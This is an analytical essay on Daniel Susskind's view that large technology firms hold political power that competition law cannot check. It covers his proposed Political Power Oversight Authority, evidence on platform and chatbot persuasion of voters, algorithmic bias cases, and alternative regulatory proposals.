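# Daniel Susskind on the Political Power of Big Tech and How to Constrain It

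## Large technology firms in a world with less work

Daniel Susskind is a British economist who studies how technology changes work and society. He was previously a policy adviser to the British government, including at 10 Downing Street. He is now Mercers' School Memorial Professor of Business at Gresham College in London and holds research posts at King's College London, Oxford and Stanford. His publisher, Penguin, lists him as a member of the government's Expert Panel on AI and the Future of Work.

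In *A World Without Work* (2020), Susskind predicts that demand for human labour will shrink over the twenty-first century. He argues that societies will then have to find a new way to share out income, restrain a handful of very powerful technology companies, and help people find purpose without a job. He uses "Big Tech" to mean companies such as Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. He thinks the danger they pose is mainly political, and he proposes a new regulator, the Political Power Oversight Authority, to deal with it.

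### Why demand for human work may shrink

People have feared for centuries that machines would leave them without work, and they have mostly been wrong. In a talk at the Oxford Martin School in January 2020, Susskind explained why by describing two forces. Machines substitute for workers in some tasks, but they also complement workers by raising demand for the tasks that machines cannot yet do, and since the Industrial Revolution this second force has been stronger. A satnav, for example, makes a taxi driver better at the job. Higher productivity also raises incomes, and people spend the extra money on goods that someone has to produce. The economy shifts too, from farms to factories to offices, so workers who lose one kind of job can move into another.

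Susskind expects machines eventually to displace workers more than they help them. Machines take on more tasks over time, a process he calls task encroachment, and the complementing force helps workers only while people are better than machines at the remaining tasks. A satnav, for example, stops helping a taxi driver once software drives the car. Richer customers may buy more goods, but that creates no jobs if machines make the goods.

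Susskind draws some of his evidence from single industries. British agriculture produces about five times as much as it did in 1860 with a tenth of the workers, and British manufacturing produces about 150 per cent more than in 1948 with 60 per cent fewer. These figures show that an industry's output can rise while its employment falls, but not that the same can happen across a whole economy, because the people who left farms and factories mostly found work elsewhere. Susskind accepts that the comparison has its limits. His argument extends to the whole economy only if machines also take over the office and service jobs that those workers moved into.

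Here he relies on a change in how engineers build AI. Economists long assumed that a programmer could automate a task only if a person could spell out the rules for doing it. Driving and medical diagnosis therefore looked safe, since drivers and doctors struggle to explain how they do what they do. Newer systems instead find patterns in large amounts of data, so their designers do not need to know how a person does the task. In *The Best Books on the Future of Work*, a September 2020 interview with Benedict King, Susskind described a Stanford system that judges whether a freckle is cancerous about as accurately as leading dermatologists do, by comparing a photograph with 129,450 past cases.

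Susskind expects demand for labour to wither gradually rather than collapse suddenly. For some years, he expects the main problem to be "frictional" technological unemployment, in which jobs exist but people lack the skills for them, live in the wrong place, or would rather stay out of work than take a job that clashes with their identity. Later comes "structural" technological unemployment, in which there is too little work to go round. Susskind told the interviewer Andy Fitch that he doubted machines with the full range of human abilities would arrive soon, but that machines with narrow skills would be disruptive enough. General-purpose AI has since advanced faster than he expected, which, if anything, shortens his timetable.

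### Inequality, meaning and the Big State

For most people a job is the main source of income, and often the only one. Labour markets already pay some workers far less than others, and Susskind treats technological unemployment as an extreme form of this inequality, in which some will earn nothing. He thinks only the state could take over sharing out income, and he calls a state that does so the Big State. It would concentrate on distribution and leave production to markets; Susskind thinks the twentieth century discredited central planning. It would tax valuable capital wherever it is in the economy, and it might also hold some of that capital for the public in a citizens' wealth fund, much as Norway's sovereign wealth fund does.

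Carlsson-Szlezak, chief economist of the Boston Consulting Group, objected in *Book Interview* (2020) that technology also lowers prices. He argued that many years of automation have not made Ford, Volkswagen and Toyota massively profitable, because much of the gain went to people who bought cheaper and better cars. Susskind conceded that he had not examined this systematically in the book, but replied that education and healthcare have become more expensive, particularly in the United States, and that falling prices help only people with enough income to spend. The car example is also relevant to Big Tech, because carmakers passed on their savings when they had rivals, and the spread of gains from AI likewise depends in part on how many firms compete to supply it.

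Susskind is less gloomy about how people will find meaning with less work than the title of his book suggests. He cites figures showing that only half of American workers get a sense of identity from their job. He would still attach conditions to a basic income, so that people who receive it contribute to their community in unpaid ways and others do not resent them.

### Why the power of technology firms belongs in a book about work

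King asked Susskind what the political influence of technology companies had to do with jobs. He answered that the technologies that displace workers also have political effects. Driverless vehicles threaten the livelihoods of several million American truck drivers, and a car that can never break a speed limit or park on a double yellow line also changes how much freedom its passengers have. The company that builds the machine therefore both removes the need for a worker and sets the terms on which everyone else uses it. Susskind recommended *Future Politics*, by his brother Jamie Susskind, for a fuller treatment of those effects.

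On this account, unemployment and corporate power have a common cause, but either could occur without the other. A company could gain great influence over public life in an economy with full employment, and machines from many small suppliers could put people out of work without making any supplier powerful. Susskind's argument about Big Tech therefore doesn't depend on his prediction about jobs.

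Less work would still make the problem harder. Susskind told Fitch that workers lose bargaining power as demand for labour falls. A strike is a weak threat to an employer who needs few staff. He wants the state to support workers as they lose what the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called "countervailing power", the ability to hold concentrated economic power in check. The Big State would also have to raise much of its revenue from the owners of valuable machines, notably large technology companies. A government that could not constrain those companies would struggle to pay for the rest of Susskind's programme.

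### Why the firms grow large

Susskind does not expect the AI industry to consist of many small companies. A review of the book, strategy+business' *A brave new workless world* (2020), notes that the methods that let machines take on so many new tasks need huge amounts of data and processing power. The engineers who can build such systems are expensive too. A company pays most of these costs before it has any customers, so one that can spread them over hundreds of millions of users has an advantage that a small competitor cannot easily match.

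Network effects, which make a service more useful to each person as more people join it, also favor large firms. Someone choosing a messaging app wants the one their friends already have, so a better app with few users may still fail. getAbstract, a publisher of book summaries, lists network effects, high building costs and large firms' habit of buying smaller ones among Susskind's reasons for expecting dominant firms. strategy+business reports that Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft spent $131 billion on 435 acquisitions in the ten years to mid-2017.

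In the preface to the paperback, dated 30 September 2020, Susskind wrote that at one point during the pandemic five technology companies had made up more than 20 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies on US stock exchanges. Apple alone was worth more than all the companies in London's FTSE 100 index. In *The age of extraction*, a later Brookings podcast episode about a book by the legal scholar Tim Wu, the presenter credited big technology companies with 80 per cent of the gains in US stocks in the year of the episode. That figure is a share of one year's gains rather than of total market value, so it is not directly comparable with Susskind's 20 per cent. Share prices also reflect what investors expect a company to earn, which makes them a rough guide to economic power and a poor guide to political power.

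According to getAbstract, Susskind argues that monopoly may not be a bad thing, because a company with large profits, such as Apple, can experiment, fail and try again without going bankrupt. He does not conclude that governments should break up large technology firms simply because they are big. The idea that monopoly can help innovation has a long history in economics, and Joseph Schumpeter is its best-known champion. A firm in a fiercely competitive market may have no spare money to attempt a risky and costly invention.

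Ariel Ezrachi, a professor of competition law at Oxford, reads the record differently. In the title of a 2022 book, he accuses "Big-Tech barons" of smashing innovation. In an interview about the book, Oxford Faculty of Law's *How Big-Tech Barons Smash Innovation*, he describes the belief that these companies promote innovation as a widely shared assumption. The total of 435 purchases doesn't settle the matter, because a large company may buy a young one to fund its growth, or may buy a future competitor to stop it growing, which economists call a killer acquisition. Apple's ability to absorb failures shows that a rich company can afford to take risks. To show that size is good for innovation overall, one would also need to know what smaller rivals would have invented in a more open market.

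Susskind's main complaint does not depend on that dispute, because even a monopoly that invents useful things and treats its customers fairly could have too much influence over how people live.

### Economic power and political power

Economic power is a firm's ability to set prices, earn excess profits or shut out rivals. Governments restrain it through competition law, which Americans call antitrust. These rules forbid cartels, in which firms that should compete agree to fix prices or divide up customers, and bar dominant firms from abusing their position. They also allow officials to stop mergers that would seriously weaken competition. Size alone is generally lawful, a position Susskind shares.

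A competition authority is the public body that enforces these rules. Its staff, many of them economists and lawyers, first work out which products customers treat as substitutes, since a firm's market share depends on which products are counted in the market. They then study prices, profits and the obstacles facing new entrants. If they find a breach, they can fine the firm or order it to change its conduct, though in some countries they must ask a court to do so. When two companies plan to merge, officials try to predict whether the merger will lead to higher prices or worse products for customers.

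In the interview with Carlsson-Szlezak, Susskind defined political power as the effect of companies on how people live together in society, or on the "social scaffolding" that supports their lives. This covers much more than lobbying or donations to parties. It includes effects on elections and parliaments, but also on the information people see and the opportunities open to them. A free social network has political power in this sense if its ranking of posts determines what millions of people read about their government, even though an official looking for high prices might find nothing wrong with it.

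The two kinds of power overlap. People can leave a service whose rules they dislike if a good alternative exists, so a competition authority that keeps markets open will sometimes also reduce a firm's political power. But competing companies might all adopt the same intrusive practice, and then more competition would not help users avoid it.

Susskind's central contrast is between the twentieth century, when the main worry about corporations "may have been" their economic power, and the twenty-first, when he says fears about their political power will replace it. This is a difference of emphasis, since Americans who campaigned against the railway and oil trusts before the First World War feared the trusts' political power as well as their economic power.

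He also makes the claim both as a forecast and as a recommendation. In the book's introduction, he predicts what people will worry about. Speaking to Carlsson-Szlezak, who had suggested that the public tolerates Big Tech because its services are free, Susskind said that a backlash had begun in the previous few years and that there ought to be more of one. Opinion polls could test the forecast, but the recommendation needs evidence that these companies affect liberty, democracy and social justice seriously enough to justify a response. Susskind thinks his own profession is badly equipped to judge this. He told King that economists have good tools for studying prices and profits, but can learn very little from them about whether a company has put somebody's liberty at risk.

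## How technology firms affect liberty, democracy and social justice

Susskind owes much of his account of political power to his brother Jamie, a barrister. The three main values in Jamie Susskind's *Future Politics* (2018) are liberty, democracy and justice, and the book argues that people who control technology hold power over others through force, scrutiny and perception-control. Jamie explained these terms in a Carnegie Council podcast, *Future Politics, with Jamie Susskind* (2018). Force means writing rules into a product so that its users cannot break them. Scrutiny means gathering data about people, who behave differently when they know someone is watching and are easier to influence once someone knows a lot about them. Perception-control means choosing what people see of the world, for example by filtering news or search results.

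Jamie also used the example of the driverless car that will not speed or park illegally, and criticised competition law, before Daniel did. A review of his book in Boston Review quotes him as saying that antitrust is organised around "markets, not forms of power", and notes that he did not set out to offer specific regulatory proposals. Daniel adds a proposal for a regulator and criticises the hold that his own profession, economics, has on the debate. He still lists the growing political power of technology companies among the main problems that AI creates in a Gresham College lecture (Susskind, 2026).

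### Liberty

Drivers can break an ordinary speed limit and take the consequences. Someone can speed to hospital with an injured child and explain why to a police officer or a court afterwards. Software that caps the car's speed removes that option, whatever the driver's reason. Susskind admitted to King that the example might seem fairly innocuous. Speeding kills people, and few of us would consider the freedom to endanger others an important liberty.

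Real driverless cars also break the law more than the example suggests. The Washington Post reported that San Francisco gave 589 parking tickets in 2024 to cars run by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company. In 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in the United States because their driver-assistance software could roll slowly through stop signs, a feature Tesla had deliberately included. Companies can therefore choose to build cars that commit minor violations. This weakens Susskind's prediction but supports his broader point, because the company now makes a decision that each driver used to make. A legislature can return some of that control to drivers, as the European Union did when it required speed-limit technology in new cars but let drivers override it.

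Scrutiny can also restrict liberty, even when nothing is forbidden. In the paperback preface, Susskind noted that during the pandemic many countries had allowed the large-scale collection of surveillance footage, phone locations and card purchases, while public debate about privacy went quiet. Jonathon Penney (2016) found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after June 2013, when newspapers revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting data from large internet companies. Governments wanted the data in both cases, so the whole effect should not be attributed to corporate power.

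### Democracy

For democracy, Susskind's main example is Facebook's role in the 2016 US presidential election, when Russian buyers placed political advertisements on the site. He also told Carlsson-Szlezak that he worried about Twitter's effect on political deliberation and on its users' view of the world.

The advertisements are weak evidence that Facebook changed an election. Facebook's general counsel, Colin Stretch, told US senators in 2017 that the Russian organisation behind them had spent about $100,000, while the Clinton and Trump campaigns had together spent $81 million on Facebook advertising. Eady and colleagues (2023) studied about 1,500 American Twitter users and found no meaningful relationship between seeing posts from Russian influence accounts and changes in attitudes or voting. But the episode shows that a private company decided, with little outside supervision, who could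 pay to address American voters.

Experiments are a better guide to how much influence a platform could have. Bond and colleagues (*Nature*, 2012) ran a trial on 61 million Facebook users on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. About 60 million saw a message encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button. Around 611,000 saw the message without the friends, and a control group of similar size saw nothing. The researchers checked about 6.3 million of these users against public voting records. People who saw their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than the control group, while the message without faces had no detectable effect. Bond and colleagues estimated that the trial produced 340,000 extra votes, most of them among friends of the people who saw the message. Jones, Bond and colleagues (*Social influence and political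 mobilization*, 2017) repeated the trial in the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in voting, even though such messages usually have less effect when many other campaigners are urging people to vote.

An effect of 0.39 points is tiny for any one person but could decide a close race. Facebook showed the message to nearly all its adult American users. If it had shown the message only to one party's supporters, it might have helped that party, and voters would have had no easy way to find out. There is no evidence that it did this, but outsiders depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal. In 2014 Facebook employees and academic colleagues published an experiment in which removing emotional posts from people's feeds changed the emotional language those people used. The experiment was criticized, and according to *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)*, a study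 of voting reminders, no major platform is known to have admitted to anything similar since.

Later experiments on news feeds found less evidence of political influence. During the 2020 election, Meta worked with academics to change what consenting users saw. Guess and colleagues (2023) studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, and gave some of them a chronological feed instead of an algorithmically ranked one for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes, knowledge and polarisation did not measurably change. Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut the content that Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, and found no measurable effect on eight kinds of political attitude.

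These are careful studies, but three months is a short time, and altering some users' feeds cannot show what would happen if everyone's feed were different. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) also pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes around the election to reduce misinformation, so the comparison was not with its usual ranking. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) did find an effect on X, formerly Twitter. They reordered the feeds of 1,256 users for ten days to show more or less hostility between parties, which changed how users felt about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

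The evidence on chatbots is stronger. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with exceptionally skilled human persuaders. British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after discussing it by text for about 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped to choose the topics, were paid to research them and could win bonuses. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did, and the AI systems moved it by a further 4.6 points. The AI remained more persuasive than debaters who had been coached, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as they did. This suggests that the AI had been more persuasive because it supplied more information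 faster.

AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, using real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A short conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The approaches that changed the most minds did not win the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A company that wanted to influence an election might therefore get further by mobilising one side's supporters than by converting opponents.

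In all these conversations, researchers had told the AI to persuade and paid people to talk to it. The experiments do not show that any company has instructed its chatbot to favour a party. In a 2026 experiment, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued against common misconceptions about economics and persuaded fewer people when they thought it was politically biased. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), with 1,500 British participants, found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent also makes it less persuasive, so secret influence is the greater worry. On present evidence, large technology companies have the means to affect a close election, but the case that they have already seriously damaged democracy is much weaker.

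### Social justice

Susskind gives the example of an automatic soap dispenser that reportedly does not respond to black people's hands. He told King that the cause was training data made up of white people's hands. That is probably wrong, since these dispensers usually work without machine learning, by sensing infrared light reflected from the hand, and dark skin reflects less of it. More likely, nobody tested the dispenser on a wide enough range of people.

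Training data matters in more complex systems. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female. The programs misclassified between 21 and 35 per cent of darker-skinned women, but fewer than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

Susskind's larger concern is that the same kind of fault could affect parole decisions or the screening of job applicants. It has already appeared in both. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruitment tool after finding that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon had trained the tool on past applications, mostly from men.

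The best-known case in criminal justice is COMPAS, a program that American courts and prison authorities use to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county. It reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, which made the program, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

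A program's high-risk label can be right equally often in two groups, yet be wrongly applied to a larger share of the people in one group who would not reoffend. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and 50 people in group A and 20 in group B will reoffend. The program labels 50 people in group A as high risk, of whom 30 reoffend, and 20 people in group B, of whom 12 reoffend. In both groups, the label is right 60 per cent of the time and the program misses 40 per cent of those who reoffend. But it wrongly labels 20 of the 50 people in group A who do not reoffend (40 per cent), and only 8 of the 80 in group B (10 per cent). When groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect program can equalise all three figures. Better data will not settle which kind of equality matters most, so somebody has to decide.

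### Why Susskind thinks competition law is the wrong tool

Susskind's case against relying on competition law, which he made to both King and Carlsson-Szlezak, can be set out in five steps:

1. Large technology companies affect liberty, democracy and social justice through the products they make.
2. These effects often have little to do with prices, profits or market concentration.
3. Competition authorities judge companies mainly by prices, profits and market concentration, and the economists who dominate them are trained to study those things.
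4. A competition authority could therefore find nothing wrong with a company whose products do serious political harm.
5. If such harm is serious enough to need policing, a different institution, with differently trained staff, should do it.

The examples support the second step. Studying Northpointe's prices would not have revealed how its errors were distributed across different groups, and Facebook's voting message was free to users. The first step is better supported for social justice than for democracy, where much of the evidence concerns what companies could do rather than what they have done.

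The third step is not true of competition law everywhere. Officials also look at quality and choice, and privacy can count as part of a product's quality. In 2019 Germany's competition authority ordered Facebook to stop combining people's data from different sources without their voluntary consent. The EU's highest court confirmed in 2023 that a competition authority may consider data-protection rules when it decides whether a dominant company has abused its position. But the German authority could act only because Facebook was dominant, and it had no power to stop a smaller company from doing the same thing.

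### Could antitrust recover its political purpose?

The third step also describes a choice that lawyers and judges made and could reverse. Tim Wu argues in *The Curse of Bigness* (2018) that the US Congress intended antitrust to deal with the wider social effects of concentrated economic power. The Worthy House's *The Curse of Bigness (Wu)* (2019) summarises his view that enforcers have largely abandoned this purpose over the past few decades. History gives Wu some support. Janeway notes in *Big Tech Is Watching and Being Watched* (2019) that Americans responded to the railways, the trusts and the giant corporations of the 1930s with concerted legal and political action.

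Robert Bork, a legal scholar and judge, led the opposing school. According to lecture slides from NYU Stern, he held that antitrust laws were always meant to protect consumers, while his critics say they were meant to stop cartels and monopolies. Bork's view came to dominate American courts. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, attacked it in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017). She argued that Amazon's low prices distracted officials from its growing control over services its rivals needed.

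Khan and Wu show that antitrust can do more than Susskind allows. A company that hosts less of public debate has less influence over it, and governments can stand up to that company more easily. On Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn’t* podcast, Wu discussed his proposals, which include separating a platform from its other businesses and making services interoperable so that users can switch more easily. Someone who disliked how one social network ranked the news could then leave without losing touch with friends.

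Even so, a revived antitrust law would deal mostly with how much power a company has, and much less with what its products do to people. Splitting a company in two would not settle whether its cars should ever be able to speed, or which measure of fairness a parole program should meet. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama similarly said on another episode of *Capitalisn't* that current antitrust cases address real economic harms but not political abuses. Widening the law's aims also has risks, since vague political aims would give powerful politicians more room to punish companies they dislike. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Big Tech's Big Time, Big Scale Problem* warns that calls to break up these companies arise partly because such politicians dislike how they behave.

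### Would breaking up the firms be enough?

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, thinks monopoly is the source of the problem. In *How to destroy surveillance capitalism?* he says we must either fix the big companies or free the internet from them, and he favours freeing it. He doubts that technology companies have found a way to control people's minds. He thinks they have influence because they dominate the places where people look for information and are rich enough to shape the rules in their favour. If he is right, breaking them up would remove most of their political power along with their economic power.

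Some of the evidence on persuasion supports him. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and found that tailoring arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 percentage points to a chatbot's persuasive effect. That finding is hard to reconcile with the fear that a company can use its data on users to steer them at will.

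But the same experiments undermine the idea that smaller companies would be harmless. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model with 8 billion parameters, which many people could run on their own computers, and used a second model to pick its most persuasive replies. This raised its effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger OpenAI model. Breaking up the large companies would not take this ability away from anyone. Across the study, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

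It would not cure the other harms either. Northpointe was a small specialist company, and no technology giant made the soap dispenser. The three face-analysis programs in *Gender Shades* came from competitors, and all three worked worst on darker-skinned women. Five rival carmakers could all sell cars that cannot exceed the speed limit, perhaps because insurers or regulators prefer them.

A product can harm people who are not its customers. A prisoner applying for parole does not choose the software that assesses the risk, and a rejected job applicant may never learn that a program read the application. The customers are the prison authority and the employer, and they may be quite satisfied with the software. Competition can make some harms worse. Boston Review blames YouTube's business model of selling viewers' attention to advertisers for the extremist videos that its autoplay served up.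 Several companies competing for the same viewers would have at least as much reason to use that model.

This reply to Doctorow is convincing, but it creates a difficulty for Susskind too. If small companies can restrict liberty or discriminate, a regulator that watches only Big Tech will miss some of the worst cases. Size matters more for democracy, because an election campaign needs an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded from the petition experiments that the main obstacle to AI-powered political action may be getting people to engage with the AI at all. Only a few companies can put a persuasive chatbot in front of a whole electorate, even though almost anyone can now build one.

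## The proposed Political Power Oversight Authority

Susskind wants governments to set up a Political Power Oversight Authority to regulate political power, much as competition authorities regulate economic power. The Authority could investigate a technology company because one of its products threatened liberty, democracy or social justice, even if the product was free and customers were happy with it.

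### What Susskind specifies

The Authority would inspect particular companies and examine their technologies "to determine whether political power is excessive or being abused", according to a passage of the book that appears in Forbes' *Review Of 'A World Without Work' (Part 2)*. Competition officials can already demand documents and, in many countries, search offices. Inspectors of political power would also need the software itself. For example, only a ranking system and its records can show how it treated different groups of people, since an internal memo would at most reveal what managers hoped it would do.

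Susskind told King that the staff should have training in fields such as moral philosophy or political science. Philosophers could help decide which kinds of error in parole software matter most. But they would need statisticians and engineers to measure the errors, and lawyers to write an order that a court would uphold. Economists would still be useful, because how a company makes money often explains why its product works as it does.

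King had asked whether governments might bring antitrust cases on political grounds. Susskind agreed with the idea but then described a separate institution. Two regulators with different aims could give a company conflicting orders. For example, a competition authority might order a social network to share data with smaller rivals, while the Authority objected that sharing would expose users to more surveillance. A government that created the Authority would have to decide which order prevailed.

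### A hypothetical case

Imagine a social network with 30 million users in one country. Six weeks before a general election, it changes its feed ranking to favour posts that attract long replies. The governing party's posts lose 5 per cent of their audience, and the main opposition party's lose 30 per cent. The company says it wanted livelier conversations and never considered the election.

Susskind doesn't specify what would trigger an investigation. The opposition might complain, or a researcher might notice the drop. Companies must notify competition authorities of large mergers, but a similar duty to report every ranking change would overwhelm the regulator, because large platforms adjust their rankings so often.

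Susskind is clearer about access to evidence, because the Authority could examine the company's technology. Inspectors could read the staff's messages about the change and the results of any pre-launch trial. They would find it much harder to tell whether the change affected the vote. Suppose 10 million opposition supporters use the network and the new ranking lowers their turnout by a tenth of a percentage point. That is 10,000 votes, enough to decide several close seats. To detect such a small effect reliably, researchers would need to know how many people voted among nearly four million supporters who saw the new ranking and as many who kept the old one. Only the company could run that experiment, and it would have to start before the election. The Authority would therefore need the power to make companies keep comparison groups, as well as the power to inspect their technology.

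Susskind's wording offers a legal test, but "excessive" and "abused" could lead to different verdicts. Managers who chose the new ranking to hurt the opposition abused their power. If the harm was accidental, there may be no abuse, but a company that can move 10,000 votes by accident may still have excessive power. Competition law usually punishes only abuse, but there are exceptions. In 2009 Britain's Competition Commission ordered BAA to sell three of its seven British airports because their common ownership was preventing competition, although BAA had not broken the law. The Authority would need a similar rule to act against excessive power that had not been abused.

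Susskind did not list any penalties when he described the idea to King or to Carlsson-Szlezak, but the comparison with a competition authority suggests fines and orders to change conduct. In this case, a fine after the election would not help the losing party. An order to restore the old ranking would have to come within days, and the governing party would complain that a state body had intervened to help its opponents.

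Susskind also leaves open how appeals would work. The company would want a court to hear its case before polling day, and both parties might too. Judges could check whether the Authority had followed its procedures and had evidence for its findings. They would have less basis for ruling on an argument that influence over 10,000 votes was not excessive.

### Why "excessive" is hard to define

Economists measure market power against the price that a company could charge if it faced effective competition. To decide which products belong in the same market, officials ask whether enough customers would switch if a single seller raised its price by 5 or 10 per cent. They can then measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. Four companies with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent give a total of 3,000, and any market above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated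 under the 2023 US merger guidelines. Experts dispute these methods and often disagree about individual cases, but they broadly agree on what they are trying to measure.

Political power has no such baseline. A social network must put posts in some order, and every order helps some people more than others. Chronological order favours people who post often, and in the 2020 election experiments it also showed users more untrustworthy content. There is also no common unit for comparing a lost vote with an unfair parole decision. Newspapers, churches and trade unions all try to sway elections, and democracies protect their right to do so, which means that influence over voters is not in itself a harm. A workable test would have to look for something more specific, such as secrecy or users' lack of alternatives.

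Germany has tried to quantify power over public opinion. Under its broadcasting rules, a company is presumed to have too much if its channels reach 30 per cent of the television audience. In 2006 the commission that applies the rule stopped Axel Springer, publisher of the newspaper *Bild*, from buying the broadcaster ProSiebenSat.1. Although the threshold was precise, the commission had to use its own judgement to convert Springer's newspaper readers into an equivalent number of viewers. It arrived at a combined share of more than 42 per cent. In 2014 a federal court ruled that the decision had been unlawful, long after Springer had given up on the purchase.

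Jamie Susskind's work suggests a way to avoid measuring effects. He is a republican in the philosophical sense, meaning he thinks people are unfree whenever someone has unaccountable power over them, however kindly that person behaves. He told Digital Trends that a republican objects to the idea of kings, not just to a particular bad king. By this standard, the company in the hypothetical case has too much power if it can change what millions of voters see without answering to anyone, whatever its motives and however many votes are affected. That is easier to establish than an effect on turnout, though it leaves open how much accountability would be enough.

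### The Digital Platform Agency

A proposal from Harvard's Shorenstein Center describes in more detail how a technology regulator could work. In *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions* (2020), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, and his co-authors Phil Verveer and Gene Kimmelman call for a federal Digital Platform Agency. They think antitrust is too slow to be enough on its own. They cite a case against American Express, which the US government began in October 2010 and the Supreme Court resolved only in June 2018.

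The agency would enforce two old duties from the common law, which judges develop through their decisions. A duty of care requires a business to take reasonable steps to avoid harming people. A duty to deal requires a business that provides an essential service to offer it to others, including rivals, on fair terms. Companies and other interested groups would help write detailed codes of conduct, which the agency would approve and enforce. If they failed to produce an adequate code, the agency could act on its own. Wheeler and his colleagues say this would let rules keep up with technology and spare companies the close supervision that governments impose on utilities.

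A code could make the hypothetical case much simpler, for example by forbidding major ranking changes in the two months before an election, or by requiring a company to announce them and keep a comparison group. Officials would then have to prove only that the company had broken the code, not that it had changed any votes. But Wheeler and his colleagues designed the agency to protect consumers and competition. A voter whose feed has changed has not obviously been harmed as a consumer, so the agency would need broader duties to do what Susskind has in mind. Letting companies help draft the codes is also a weakness, because the largest ones can afford the most lawyers and may prefer rules that smaller rivals would struggle to follow.

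### The Digital Republic

In *The Digital Republic* (2022), Daniel Susskind's brother Jamie proposes several institutions to do the work that Daniel would give to a single authority. Randomly selected citizens would meet to study difficult questions about technology and recommend answers. Tribunals would let individuals challenge important decisions that algorithms make about them. Regulators would inspect and certify high-risk systems, and people in responsible positions in the industry would have professional duties, as doctors and lawyers do. Jamie also argues that the law should give the state no more power than these tasks require.

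He does not trust companies to create such checks voluntarily. Jamie Susskind, in *Digital Technology Demands A New Political Philosophy*, recalls that Mark Zuckerberg once let Facebook's users comment on new policies and, if enough commented, vote on them. The scheme ended in 2012. In the last vote, nearly nine in ten of about 670,000 voters opposed the company's plans, which included abolishing the votes. Facebook went ahead because it had promised to respect the result only if 30 per cent of its roughly one billion users voted. In Democracy Paradox's *Jamie Susskind Explains How to Use Republican Ideals to Govern Technology* (2023), he says the problem is "not Zuckerberg or Musk, but the idea of a Zuckerberg or Musk".

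The tribunals would fill a gap in the Authority's design. A prisoner who thinks a risk score is wrong needs someone to reconsider it, and a general investigation of the software company may come too late. The citizens' meetings would also give ordinary people a say in what counts as excessive power. But these additions would make the system more complex, since a company might have to satisfy a regulator, a certification scheme and a tribunal. The organisers of a citizens' meeting can also influence its conclusions by choosing the questions and expert witnesses. Tribunals would not help much in the election case, because no individual voter could show that the new ranking had changed the result.

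### Does the proposal expect too much of the state?

The Forbes reviewer calls Susskind's analysis of work a tour de force but finds his remedies much less convincing. The reviewer thinks they depend on an "apolitical, competent and honest administrative state" and compares the likely result to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which many Americans see as a symbol of inefficiency.

Competence is a serious worry for a technology regulator. The engineers it needs could earn far more at the companies it inspects, and a regulator that cannot follow the technology has to rely on the company's explanation. In a similar case, the US Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 Max to Boeing employees. Congressional investigators criticised the arrangement after two crashes killed 346 people.

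The best reply is that without a regulator, even an imperfect one, companies would make these decisions alone, with their own interests at stake. Governments already run competition, medicines and aviation regulators that do useful work despite their failures. This is a good argument for having a regulator, but not for giving it every power at once. A new body could begin by requiring companies to disclose and test their systems, because mistakes there would be easier to correct than a mistaken order in the middle of an election.

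### The comparison with China

The same reviewer lists the Authority among policies that Susskind borrows from authoritarian systems, and says China's campaign against companies such as Ant Group and Didi is exactly this kind of regulation. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted Ant's share sale, due to raise more than $34 billion, days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised them. In July 2021 they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi, days after it listed its shares in New York.

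Susskind's stated aims are very different from China's, since he wants to protect liberty and democracy. The reviewer also weakens his own comparison with China by likening the Authority to the Federal Trade Commission, an American agency that has to defend its decisions in court. Independent judges, published reasons and a free press make it much harder for a regulator to punish a company for criticising the government. But good aims would not be enough to keep the Authority from becoming a political weapon, so the comparison is still a strong reason to write the appeal process into the law that creates the Authority.

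### Who should decide contested values?

In his Oxford Martin School lecture, Susskind said he expected huge disagreement about how to constrain technology companies. Moral philosophers disagree too. Some would accept a small loss of privacy to save many lives, while others regard privacy as a right that governments may not trade away. Their training helps them see what follows from each view, but it does not entitle them to choose for everyone else.

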